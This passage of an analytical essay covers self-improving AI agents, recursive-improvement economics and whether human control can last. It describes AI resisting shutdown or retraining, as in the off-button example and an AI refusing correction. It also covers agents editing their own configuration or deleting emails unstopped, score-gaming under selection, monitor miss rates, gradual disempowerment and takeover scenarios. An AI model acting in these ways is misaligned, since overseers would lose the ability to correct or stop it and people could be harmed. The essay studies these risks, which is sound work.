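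*Hyperagents*, published in March 2026 by a team including some of the same researchers, puts this procedure inside the program the system can edit. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that modifies both parts. The researchers kept the archive and tested the system on coding, paper review, robotics and grading mathematics.

In the paper-review task, an agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. Median accuracy over five runs rose from 0 to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for an existing AI reviewer. In the robotics task, an agent wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The system practised on walking forward and was then tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, and the robots usually learned to jump instead of standing tall.

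The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored a median of zero on both tests. After the researchers rewrote its instructions by hand for each task, it reached 59 per cent and 0.348, and its difference from the hyperagents was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved about as much as the older system. The main advantage of an editable procedure was therefore that it saved people the work of adapting the system.

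The rise from 0 to 71 per cent also overstates how much the system learned about judging papers. The first agent scored zero because it didn't put its answers in the required format. Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the final score is only about 21 points better than chance.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the system learned how to improve. It used the editing parts of hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics. These parts were kept fixed and had 50 iterations to build agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original editing part produced a median gain of zero, while the transferred ones produced substantial gains. Some hyperagents had developed a persistent memory and a way to track performance, which are useful for almost any task. However, the first grading agent had also scored zero because of its format, so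 some of the gain again came from learning the format.

Later projects have mostly refined how the system searches. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group. An agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the descendants' group performance exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it.

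Earlier self-improving systems usually based each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different agents handled the same task and how agents behaved across tasks, which helps it find more widely useful changes.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which describes a system that designs optimisation methods, calls hyperagents "fully open-ended". This claim remains unproven under the definition of open-endedness as novelty plus learnability. The hyperagent experiments used a limited set of tasks, and the researchers who ran them say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

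### Who sets the goal

In all these systems, people chose what counts as an improvement, even when the system could edit a great deal of its own code.

| System | What it can edit | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and workflow | The model, the benchmark, the selection of parents and the procedure for proposing edits |
| Hyperagents | The tools, the workflow and the procedure for proposing edits | The model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the selection of parents |

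The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a system that could change its final goal would keep it. The system copies high-scoring agents more often, whether or not a high score is their goal. Any process that selects for scores can also favour agents that raise the score without doing the intended work.

Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, which would be closer to true open-endedness. People would then set only the rule for generating tasks and have less control over what the agents become good at.

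### Whether improvement feeds on itself

AI companies are larger self-improvement loops made up of people, models and computing hardware. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 paper on this loop by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. If AI could do all their work, companies could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions of researchers, and those copies could then help build better AI systems.

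In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company released its coding tool. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

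These figures show that the companies have come to rely heavily on AI, but they don't measure how much faster research is going. More code may not mean more discoveries, and spending measures how much AI is used, not how much it helps. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

The Decoder reports that the evaluation organisation METR tested more directly how much AI contributes, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the record program from March 2026, which was already highly optimised, and up to $10,000 of computing each. They made only small contributions, though newer models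 might do better.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a self-improving AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. If the robot can pick only the low apples, it may save a lot of work at first and then run out of apples it can reach. So an early burst of progress would not show that improvement could continue without people.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out when it could. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computing. Let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves and C the capabilities of the resulting AI. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates if

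ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 per cent. The first term measures how past progress directly affects further progress, and is smaller when good ideas become harder to find. The product measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

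Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent. The total is then 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.8 rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and growth speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this condition with data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. They calculated that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the loop to sustain an acceleration alone. Reports from AI engineers suggested a gain of about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, that gain makes researchers about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15 per cent. On these figures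 the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

This gives some support to Thorstad's objection that harder problems can cancel out the benefits of self-improvement. But in a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop could also weaken if research ran short of data or of computing power for experiments. Or AI could get much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other work.

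*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that AI progress can be fast without amplifying itself, for example because researchers are productive to begin with. A self-improvement loop may also start to amplify itself before anyone notices an acceleration.

Growth also depends on how quickly each round of self-improvement can be completed. Suppose every round doubles AI capabilities, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, so in theory capabilities become infinite after 24 months. But if a round can never take less than a month, capabilities eventually double once a month, which is extremely fast but never makes them infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies the time each round takes, or generation time, as a neglected factor and argues that growth to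 infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

The argument in the paper by Hinton and others doesn't depend on infinite growth, because a year at ten times the usual rate would compress a decade of progress into 12 months. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. However, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they accept that these obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, might slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Their forecast concerns full automation, so it is compatible with the finding that today's loop is too weak.

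### What speed reveals about goals

The measurements above concern how fast AI could improve, and the equations have no term for its goals. If a complexity maximiser and a paperclip maker were equally good at AI research, they would improve themselves equally fast.

Speed can still affect goals indirectly. Suppose people need three months to check whether a new AI has the goals they intended. If a new generation appears every six months, they can finish each check before the next generation arrives. If one appears every two weeks, about six more will have appeared by the time they finish checking the first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the related point that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would matter much more if those systems could fully build their own successors.

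Training gives more direct evidence about goals. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano argues that current training methods produce models whose goal is to get high scores. If he is right, the goals of a self-improving AI may depend heavily on what its developers reward.

### Models left without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models three times each without a task, telling each agent that it could "do what you want". The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when an agent wrote first, but they couldn't run code or act on the outside world. Each run lasted ten cycles, and an agent's closing note from one cycle became its starting point for the next.

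Three kinds of behaviour appeared:

- In seven runs, agents gave themselves projects. One studied how ants find their way, invented an algorithm with "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes, wrote a program for it and then looked for bugs.
- In four runs, agents experimented on themselves. One predicted what it would do first in its next cycle and got it wrong.
- In seven runs, agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

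OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy, and xAI's Grok 4 did something different in each of its three runs. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design rather than self-awareness.

The models behaved less alike than one might expect if every sufficiently capable AI tended towards one goal, and none of the three patterns amounts to maximising complexity. But the study is weak evidence either way. Ten cycles are too few to show where an agent would settle, and the prompt was not neutral, because it described the agent as built for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. An agent's choice of activity may also be a poor guide to its final goals.

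Anthropic found a more uniform result when it let two copies of a model talk to each other. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model in May 2025, covers 200 of these 30-turn conversations. In 90 to 100 per cent of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They usually moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, and many conversations ended in Sanskrit words, emojis or near-silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The same pattern appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of tests that gave the model a specific task or role.

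The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in 2025 that the model leans slightly towards spiritual themes and that the conversation amplifies this leaning. If the odds of a spiritual topic start at 1 to 1,000 and each turn multiplies them by 1.3, they reach about 2.6 to 1 in favour after 30 turns. A leaning too weak to notice in a single answer could therefore dominate a long exchange between two copies that share it. This explanation is plausible, but the system card doesn't test it.

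Of the evidence so far, these conversations come closest to an end state, and they ended in repetition. An observer who had read several could predict much of the next one, so by the earlier definition they did not stay open-ended for long. They also show that a system can drift towards a state that its designers did not choose and that gives it no obvious competitive advantage. A separate question is whether the models would return to this state after an interruption, or stay in it while pursuing a goal.

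### Narrowing output

Other experiments show a similar loss of variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) traced part of the problem to training on human preferences, which made a model's answers less varied than training on examples alone.

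Feedback can make the narrowing worse. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected a model that draws pictures from descriptions and one that describes pictures in a loop. They ran the loop for 100 rounds from many different starting prompts. The pictures converged on about a dozen stock themes, such as lighthouses in storms and grand interiors.

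A model can also lose variety by learning from its own output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained successive language models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and after several generations the output became repetitive and often made no sense. If an idea appears in one of every 1,000 texts and the next model learns from a random sample of 1,000, the sample has about a 37 per cent chance of missing the idea. If later models can't rediscover it, the loss is permanent, and the system has entered what is called an absorbing state.

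Collapse depends on throwing the old data away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to the old. In a simple mathematical model, replacing it makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times as large as after the first. If the old data stays, the error after n generations is at most

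1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large as after the first, which never exceeds about 1.65. Experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the old data stayed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive helps in a similar way, by keeping alternatives that the system would otherwise lose. But preserving variety is easier than producing new variety indefinitely. A system with an archive of metaphors about rivers and weavers won't produce many others without new input, such as human writing, measurements of the world or a task that the old metaphors don't fit.

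## What lasting human control would require

In the self-improvement experiments so far, people chose the benchmarks and could stop the run at any time. Human control would be an end state only if people kept powers like these through every later round of self-improvement, including rounds that produce systems far more capable than any human.

### Stopping, endorsing and choosing

"Human control" can mean three things. People may have the power to stop or correct an AI system, they may endorse the goals it pursues, and they may choose together where AI should take the world in the long run. Any of these can exist without the others.

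| Case | Can people stop or correct the AI? | Do most people endorse its goals? | Did people choose the direction together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benevolent AI guardian that nobody can switch off | No | Yes | No |
| AI police and soldiers that obey one ruler | Only the ruler can | No | No |
| Self-copying space probes launched after a worldwide vote | No | Yes, at the launch | Yes, once |
| AI systems that run the economy and that nobody can afford to turn off | In law, but hardly in practice | Partly | No |

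*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes a small version of the guardian. ChatGPT refuses to help anyone mix a poison, even an OpenAI employee. Most people endorse the refusal, but the system is not doing what its user asks. OpenAI keeps control because it can retrain the model. If a far more capable AI refused retraining because it thought its own goals were better, people would no longer control it, even if those goals were admirable.

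The ruler's case shows why obedience is not enough, since a perfectly obedient machine army would fire on a crowd when ordered to, while human soldiers can refuse. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post, lists ways AI could help someone carry out a coup, including secret loyalties (hidden objectives that make a system favour one person or group) and "successful alignment to bad values".

The last row describes control that people give away. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose rivals all use AI advisers. The executive's own AI gives good advice "over and over again", so the executive's job shrinks to approving it. The executive can still refuse the advice, but doing so would mean losing to the competition.

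In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that near-total human control of generally intelligent agents is impossible even in principle. A robot waiter that could handle whatever happened in a restaurant would need autonomy, imagination, creativity and lifelong learning, and these same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. What it learned after leaving the factory could also weaken the good behaviour it started with. He concludes that people can expect at most "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

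An AI that can disobey will not necessarily tend to, and people can stop a system without predicting everything it does, just as a train passenger can pull the emergency brake without understanding the engine. But if Minai is right, being able to stop the system matters a great deal. An AI that did something unacceptable once in every million actions would do so about a thousand times in a billion actions. If one in a thousand of those unacceptable actions could not be undone, people should expect about one irreversible mistake per billion actions.

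### Surprise and understanding

An open-ended system has to keep surprising its observer while remaining learnable. The surprises make control harder, because people can't check an output in advance if they can't predict it. But people who understand what the system has produced so far can better judge what comes next, so learnability makes control easier.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new, but it couldn't learn the principles behind them. If an AI's work became so complex that people were in the mouse's position, they could not give informed oversight. The system would also no longer be open-ended for them, though it might still be for another AI with a better memory. An AI system could therefore keep making discoveries forever even if no human could follow any of them.

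Suppose an AI writes 10,000 scientific papers a year and a specialist can read 200. After ten years, the specialist is 98,000 papers behind, which is 490 years of reading. If the AI condenses every hundred papers into one, the specialist can keep up but must trust the summaries. Hughes and colleagues suggest building systems whose goal is to teach their observers, and systems that point out unexpected and possibly important results. They regard this as necessary for usefulness as well as safety, since a discovery is hard to use if nobody understands it.

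People would also need to be able to steer the system, which they may not be able to do even if they understand it. An open-ended system often has no clear objective for people to adjust, and in a field as broad as mathematics it might end up proving only obscure theorems. Hughes and colleagues say that directing such a system while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, trace the problem to designers' indirect influence on these systems. The algorithm may reward something other than what the designer wants, and the resulting agents may want something else again. Evolution, for instance, selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who care about justice. Ecoffet et al. compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy rather than to a product designer.

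People have controlled how some animal populations changed and lost control of others. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and others tamed foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and didn't solve the problem they were brought in for, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". This may be largely because the breeders decided which animals reproduced, whereas the toads and bees bred on their own. If this carries over to AI, people can steer an open-ended system for as long as they control which of its products get copied. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers had this control because they fixed the rule for choosing parents.

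Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether designers should always want control. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from people going beyond what evolution rewarded, and that it may be desirable for an AI to outgrow its incentives too. That might turn out well, but the designers would not decide the outcome.

The paper offers few confident recommendations, but it proposes experiments, such as running one open-ended search for a while, splitting it into copies with different random choices, and measuring how far the copies diverge. If the copies ended up similar, designers could predict the general outcome without predicting each step.

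### Safety certificates that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, put the problem in terms of the definition of open-endedness. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would do, and let Mₜ be what the observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

and the observer accepts an artifact if this is no more than some threshold ε. The trouble is that a system can pass this test today and produce something over the threshold later. For a fixed program, one thorough inspection may be enough, but an open-ended system needs inspection for as long as it runs.

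Novelty alone does not guarantee that a certificate will expire, since a system could keep inventing harmless new card games forever. But some current agents already show how one can expire. Sheth and colleagues cite reports of two incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent. In one, an agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

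They also describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They assert this without proof. The trade-off is plausible when the amount of oversight is fixed, but better monitoring could presumably improve safety without reducing speed or novelty. Games and art can tolerate more exploration, while drug discovery may need to go slowly.

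One suggestion is a complexity budget, which limits how much each artifact may differ from the last. A system with such a budget can still meet the formal definition of open-endedness, because the definition allows novelties to keep getting smaller. People could therefore keep control of an open-ended system by slowing it to a pace they can follow, but a rival without such a limit could move faster.

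Another suggestion is layered oversight, in which cheap automated monitors check everything and pass suspicious cases to people. Suppose a system produces 1,000 artifacts a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. If the monitor flags 2 per cent of all artifacts but misses 1 per cent of the harmful ones, people have to examine 20 a day, and a harmful one gets through about once every three years. If output grows a hundredfold, people have to examine 2,000 a day, and a harmful one gets through about every ten days. To let through no more harmful artifacts than before, the monitor would have to cut its miss rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Sheth and colleagues suggest that the overseers could also be open-ended systems that improve alongside the system they watch, but people would then need a way to control the overseers too.

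### How long control would last

The earlier model with two states, human control and autonomous AI, shows how reliable control would have to be. Suppose people have a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control in each round of self-improvement and can never regain it. The chance that they still have it after 1,000 rounds is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If rounds take a year, 1,000 of them last a millennium, but if they take a week, they last about 19 years.

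Now suppose that people who have lost control have a 10 per cent chance of regaining it in each round. In the long run, they are in control for

0.10 / (0.001 + 0.10) ≈ 99 per cent

of the time. They will almost certainly lose control at some point, but on average each lapse lasts only ten rounds. Without recovery, even making losses ten times rarer only postpones the same result, since the chance of keeping control is again about 37 per cent after 10,000 rounds.

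The 99 per cent figure depends on the chance of recovery staying the same throughout a lapse. An AI that had escaped control would probably use the time to make itself harder to stop. If the chance of recovery starts at 10 per cent and halves every round, people have about a 19 per cent chance of ever regaining control. If the loss of control kills everyone, recovery is impossible from the start.

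These numbers are illustrative, and real rounds would not be independent. A flaw that one generation of AI passed to the next could make a series of losses likely, and a good safety method could protect every later generation.

### Corrigibility through self-modification

An AI is corrigible if it does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI showed why this is hard to build into an agent that maximises a fixed goal. Suppose an AI expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps running and none if someone presses its off button, and there is an even chance that someone will. If it leaves the button alone, it will make 500 paperclips on average. If disabling the button means making 10 fewer paperclips, it can still make 990, so it disables the button.

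One remedy is to credit the AI, whenever someone presses the shutdown button, with the value it would have expected from continuing to run. It then expects 1,000 paperclips whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to give up 10 to disable the button. But this indifference is too weak for an AI that rewrites itself. If deleting the shutdown code freed enough memory to make one more paperclip, the AI would expect 1,001 and would create a successor with no off button, even though it wasn't trying to escape shutdown.

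So corrigibility would last only if preserving it were one of the AI's own goals. The usual reason for agents to protect their final goals would then work in people's favour, because an AI with the goal of letting people correct it would have the same goal for its successors. But nobody knows how to state this goal precisely or check that a trained network has it. If an undetected error removed the goal in one rewrite in a thousand, that alone would produce the 0.1 per cent risk in the calculation above.

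A different approach makes the AI uncertain about what people want. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley described an "off-switch game" in which a robot can act, switch itself off or let a human decide. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 1 on average. Deferring to a human who knows whether the action would do harm is worth 7, because the human blocks it when it would. Even if the human makes the wrong choice a tenth of the time, deferring is worth 5.7.

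The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it learns. Once it is 99 per cent sure the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to the same fallible human is worth about 8.9. A self-improving AI would probably become better informed while the human kept making mistakes at the same rate. Uncertainty therefore gives an AI a good reason to accept correction early on, but that reason may not last.

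### Improving together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster of Meta propose "co-improvement", in which people and AI do AI research together and make each other more capable. They want researchers to pursue this instead of trying to remove people from the self-improvement loop. They would test how well AI systems collaborate at every stage of research, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and train them to collaborate better, much as companies have done with coding. They argue that this would be faster than autonomous self-improvement as well as safer, because people and AI are still good at different things.

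Research that relies on human judgement probably would not stay faster than research done by AI alone. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including ten days of human judgement. If AI does the other 90 days' work 90 times as fast, the project takes 11 days. A rival whose AI also makes the judgements, equally well and at the same speed, needs only about 1.1 days. So the more AI speeds up the rest of the work, the more a company stands to gain by leaving people out.

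Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, but they also want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making. Such a system does not need human researchers, so people would stay involved only because of a rule or the system's own goals. Co-improvement could still help a lot by giving people more chances to notice mistakes and shape those goals along the way. But it is a plan for reaching superintelligence, so something else would have to keep people in control afterwards.

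### Not building autonomous general AI

People could also decide not to build the systems that would be hardest to control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) says the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An AI that predicts protein shapes can be highly intelligent without being general, and a chatbot can be general while people supervise each step. Only a system with all three properties could replace people wholesale. He recommends what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three.

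His proposals include legal limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI, strict liability for harm caused by systems that combine the three properties, and tighter regulation of riskier systems. He thinks governments could enforce the limits because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and the chips could contain security features. He thinks such limits would be needed even if AIs were obedient, because a country about to gain a powerful and perfectly obedient AI would frighten its rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons.

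A fixed limit on computing power would not stay effective. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a dangerous system every year, a limit set at a thousandth of what such a system needs today would be enough to build one within about ten years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it might apply to ordinary computers. This route therefore depends on institutions that can keep enforcing an increasingly strict rule while the gains from breaking it grow.

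Aguirre allows that humanity might one day choose to build "more sovereign systems", but only deliberately, and only once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) distinguish AI that achieves the objectives people set, AI that also adapts to a changing environment, and AI that develops its own objectives. They oppose the last kind whenever it lacks responsible human oversight, and they reject any time limit on this opposition, saying that some of their reasons will never expire.

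Such a ban would rule out systems that choose their own problems without supervision, which are the ones most likely to start pursuing complexity without being asked to. It would still allow some open-ended AI, such as a chess program that can surprise and teach human players for years while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

### Locking in values or institutions

People might use AI to make an arrangement permanent instead of relying on continual vigilance. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make this technically possible. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and disagree about what the founders meant. Software could avoid this by comparing stored copies of its goals, as in the earlier singleton example, and by storing AI systems that understand those goals well enough to apply them to new situations.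 An institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years if no outside power was strong enough to overthrow it.

The argument concerns what is possible, and it assumes that someone can give AI systems the intended goals. If it is right, it is a serious answer to the claim that nothing can last. But it applies to almost any values, so a dictator or a complexity maximiser could use the same methods.

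Lock-in can also destroy the human control it is supposed to protect. Suppose a generation permanently fixes the goals of all AI systems after a fair vote. Later generations then live under goals that other people chose, and they can't correct a mistake. The people in the table who launched the space probes are in this position. For control to last, a society would have to lock in a procedure rather than goals, such as a rule that living people may revise the goals of AI systems at any time. This is riskier than fixing the goals, because a future majority could vote to give up the power to revise them. Forbidding such a vote would protect that power by limiting what people can choose.

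### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control without any AI escaping or any law changing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if everyone can still vote.

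Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would threaten most of its revenue. If AI companies later provide 95 per cent of that revenue, the same strike would cost the government at most 5 per cent. The workers would have the same legal rights as before but much less influence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* holds that this could happen without any single breakthrough or any AI system with hostile goals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents at once. In its version of the scenario, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. Much of the remedy would then lie outside the AI systems, in how society uses them and provides for people.

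In the two-state model, gradual disempowerment matters because it could reduce the chance of recovery while no one yet thinks control has been lost. There may be no particular round that would set off an alarm.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two of these scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. That assumption needs a defence, because mass unemployment might lead to riots, new laws or a collapse in consumer spending, any of which could interrupt AI development. Such a scenario is most plausible if people lose their economic leverage before they become alarmed enough to use it.

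Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption suggests another objection. If people's AI assistants really served them, the assistants could warn them of what was coming and help them organise against it. This would help but not fully solve the problem, because an honest assistant might tell every company owner that replacing workers is bad for society, but that being the only one to refuse would mean bankruptcy. The owners would need an enforceable agreement. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore calls for international coordination and major changes in society, as well as more research.

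### The pacing commitments of 2026

In September 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies began to call for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic had committed on its own to embedding evaluators and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

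Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Companies can also withdraw such promises. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

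A slower pace makes control last for more rounds only if people use the extra time to make each round safer or to improve their chances of recovery. Otherwise, the chance of keeping control for 1,000 rounds stays at 37 per cent, whether those rounds take 20 years or 200. Embedded evaluators could help with both, by catching a dangerous model before a company uses it to build the next one and by noticing sooner when something has gone wrong.

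These commitments are meant for a transition in which human experts can still judge what AI systems are doing. They don't specify who would evaluate the systems once they became too advanced for human experts to judge, or who would have the authority to stop development permanently.

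## How the outcomes compare for humans and for other values

Lasting human control would take constant effort, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. If autonomous AI systems left people alone and made good use of the rest of the universe, losing control might be acceptable. If they killed everyone to build something worthless, people would have reason to make almost any sacrifice to prevent it.

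### Whether people would survive

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so some effective accelerationists expect superintelligent AIs to leave it alone and use the rest of the solar system. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose a little energy by leaving a gap for the Earth, and would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss if it got nothing in return. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and being rich gives him no reason to hand $77 to any particular stranger.

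An AI might instead take only as much energy as it needed and stop. Yudkowsky doubts that this would last, because a company whose AI settled in the woods with one solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build a more ambitious one. Complexity maximisers have no obvious stopping point, since more energy nearly always lets them increase whatever measure they maximise. At room temperature, the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 6 × 10³⁷ bit erasures a second, which a logical depth maximiser could use in its computations.

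The AI might also take the Sun apart for its matter. The Sun contains most of the mass within four light years, and *On Eating the Sun* explains that mass-energy limits how fast a computer can calculate and how much it can store. Without the Sun, the Earth would need artificial light. Providing this at today's brightness for a billion years would take about 5.5 × 10³³ joules, or three parts in 100 trillion of the energy in the Sun's mass. That is an even smaller share of the AI's available energy than leaving a gap would take, but the AI would have to light the Earth deliberately.

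People might also be a threat to the AI, because they have built one superintelligence and could build another. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing them would probably be easier than guarding against whatever they built next.

People might be able to trade with the AI in return for being left alone. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that this doesn't guarantee the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking the other's land. When cars replaced horses, many horses were slaughtered because their work was no longer worth their feed. To keep their sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same light.

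People would survive a complexity maximiser only if nothing else it could do with their atoms scored higher. Forests and cities are complex, so the Earth as it is would add to the AI's score. But suppose the Earth adds 100 units, and a planet-sized computer made from the same matter would add 10,000. The AI would build the computer, perhaps after storing a record of the Earth to keep some of the original 100.

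The best counter-argument is that an AI might care slightly about people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which would lose it less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If the AI gave human survival a millionth of the weight it gave everything else, it would value that survival more than a thousand times as much as the lost resources. The AI might have picked up this concern in training, or other powerful beings who cared about people might offer it something in return for sparing them. It might still boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter.

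Redwood Research puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85 per cent. It estimates about a 20 per cent chance that slight concern would not be enough, because the AI might be impatient, caught in a race with other AIs, or never act on it. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that slight concern exists and is enough. The takeover itself could also kill people, and an AI might want them dead. With these risks included, it estimates about a 25 per cent chance of extinction if misaligned AIs take over, and an average death toll of about half of everyone alive.

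These numbers are guesses, and one reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that an AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The numbers also don't apply to a strict complexity maximiser, which by definition does not value human survival for its own sake. Its only remaining reasons to spare humans would be that others offer it something in return or that it is uncertain.

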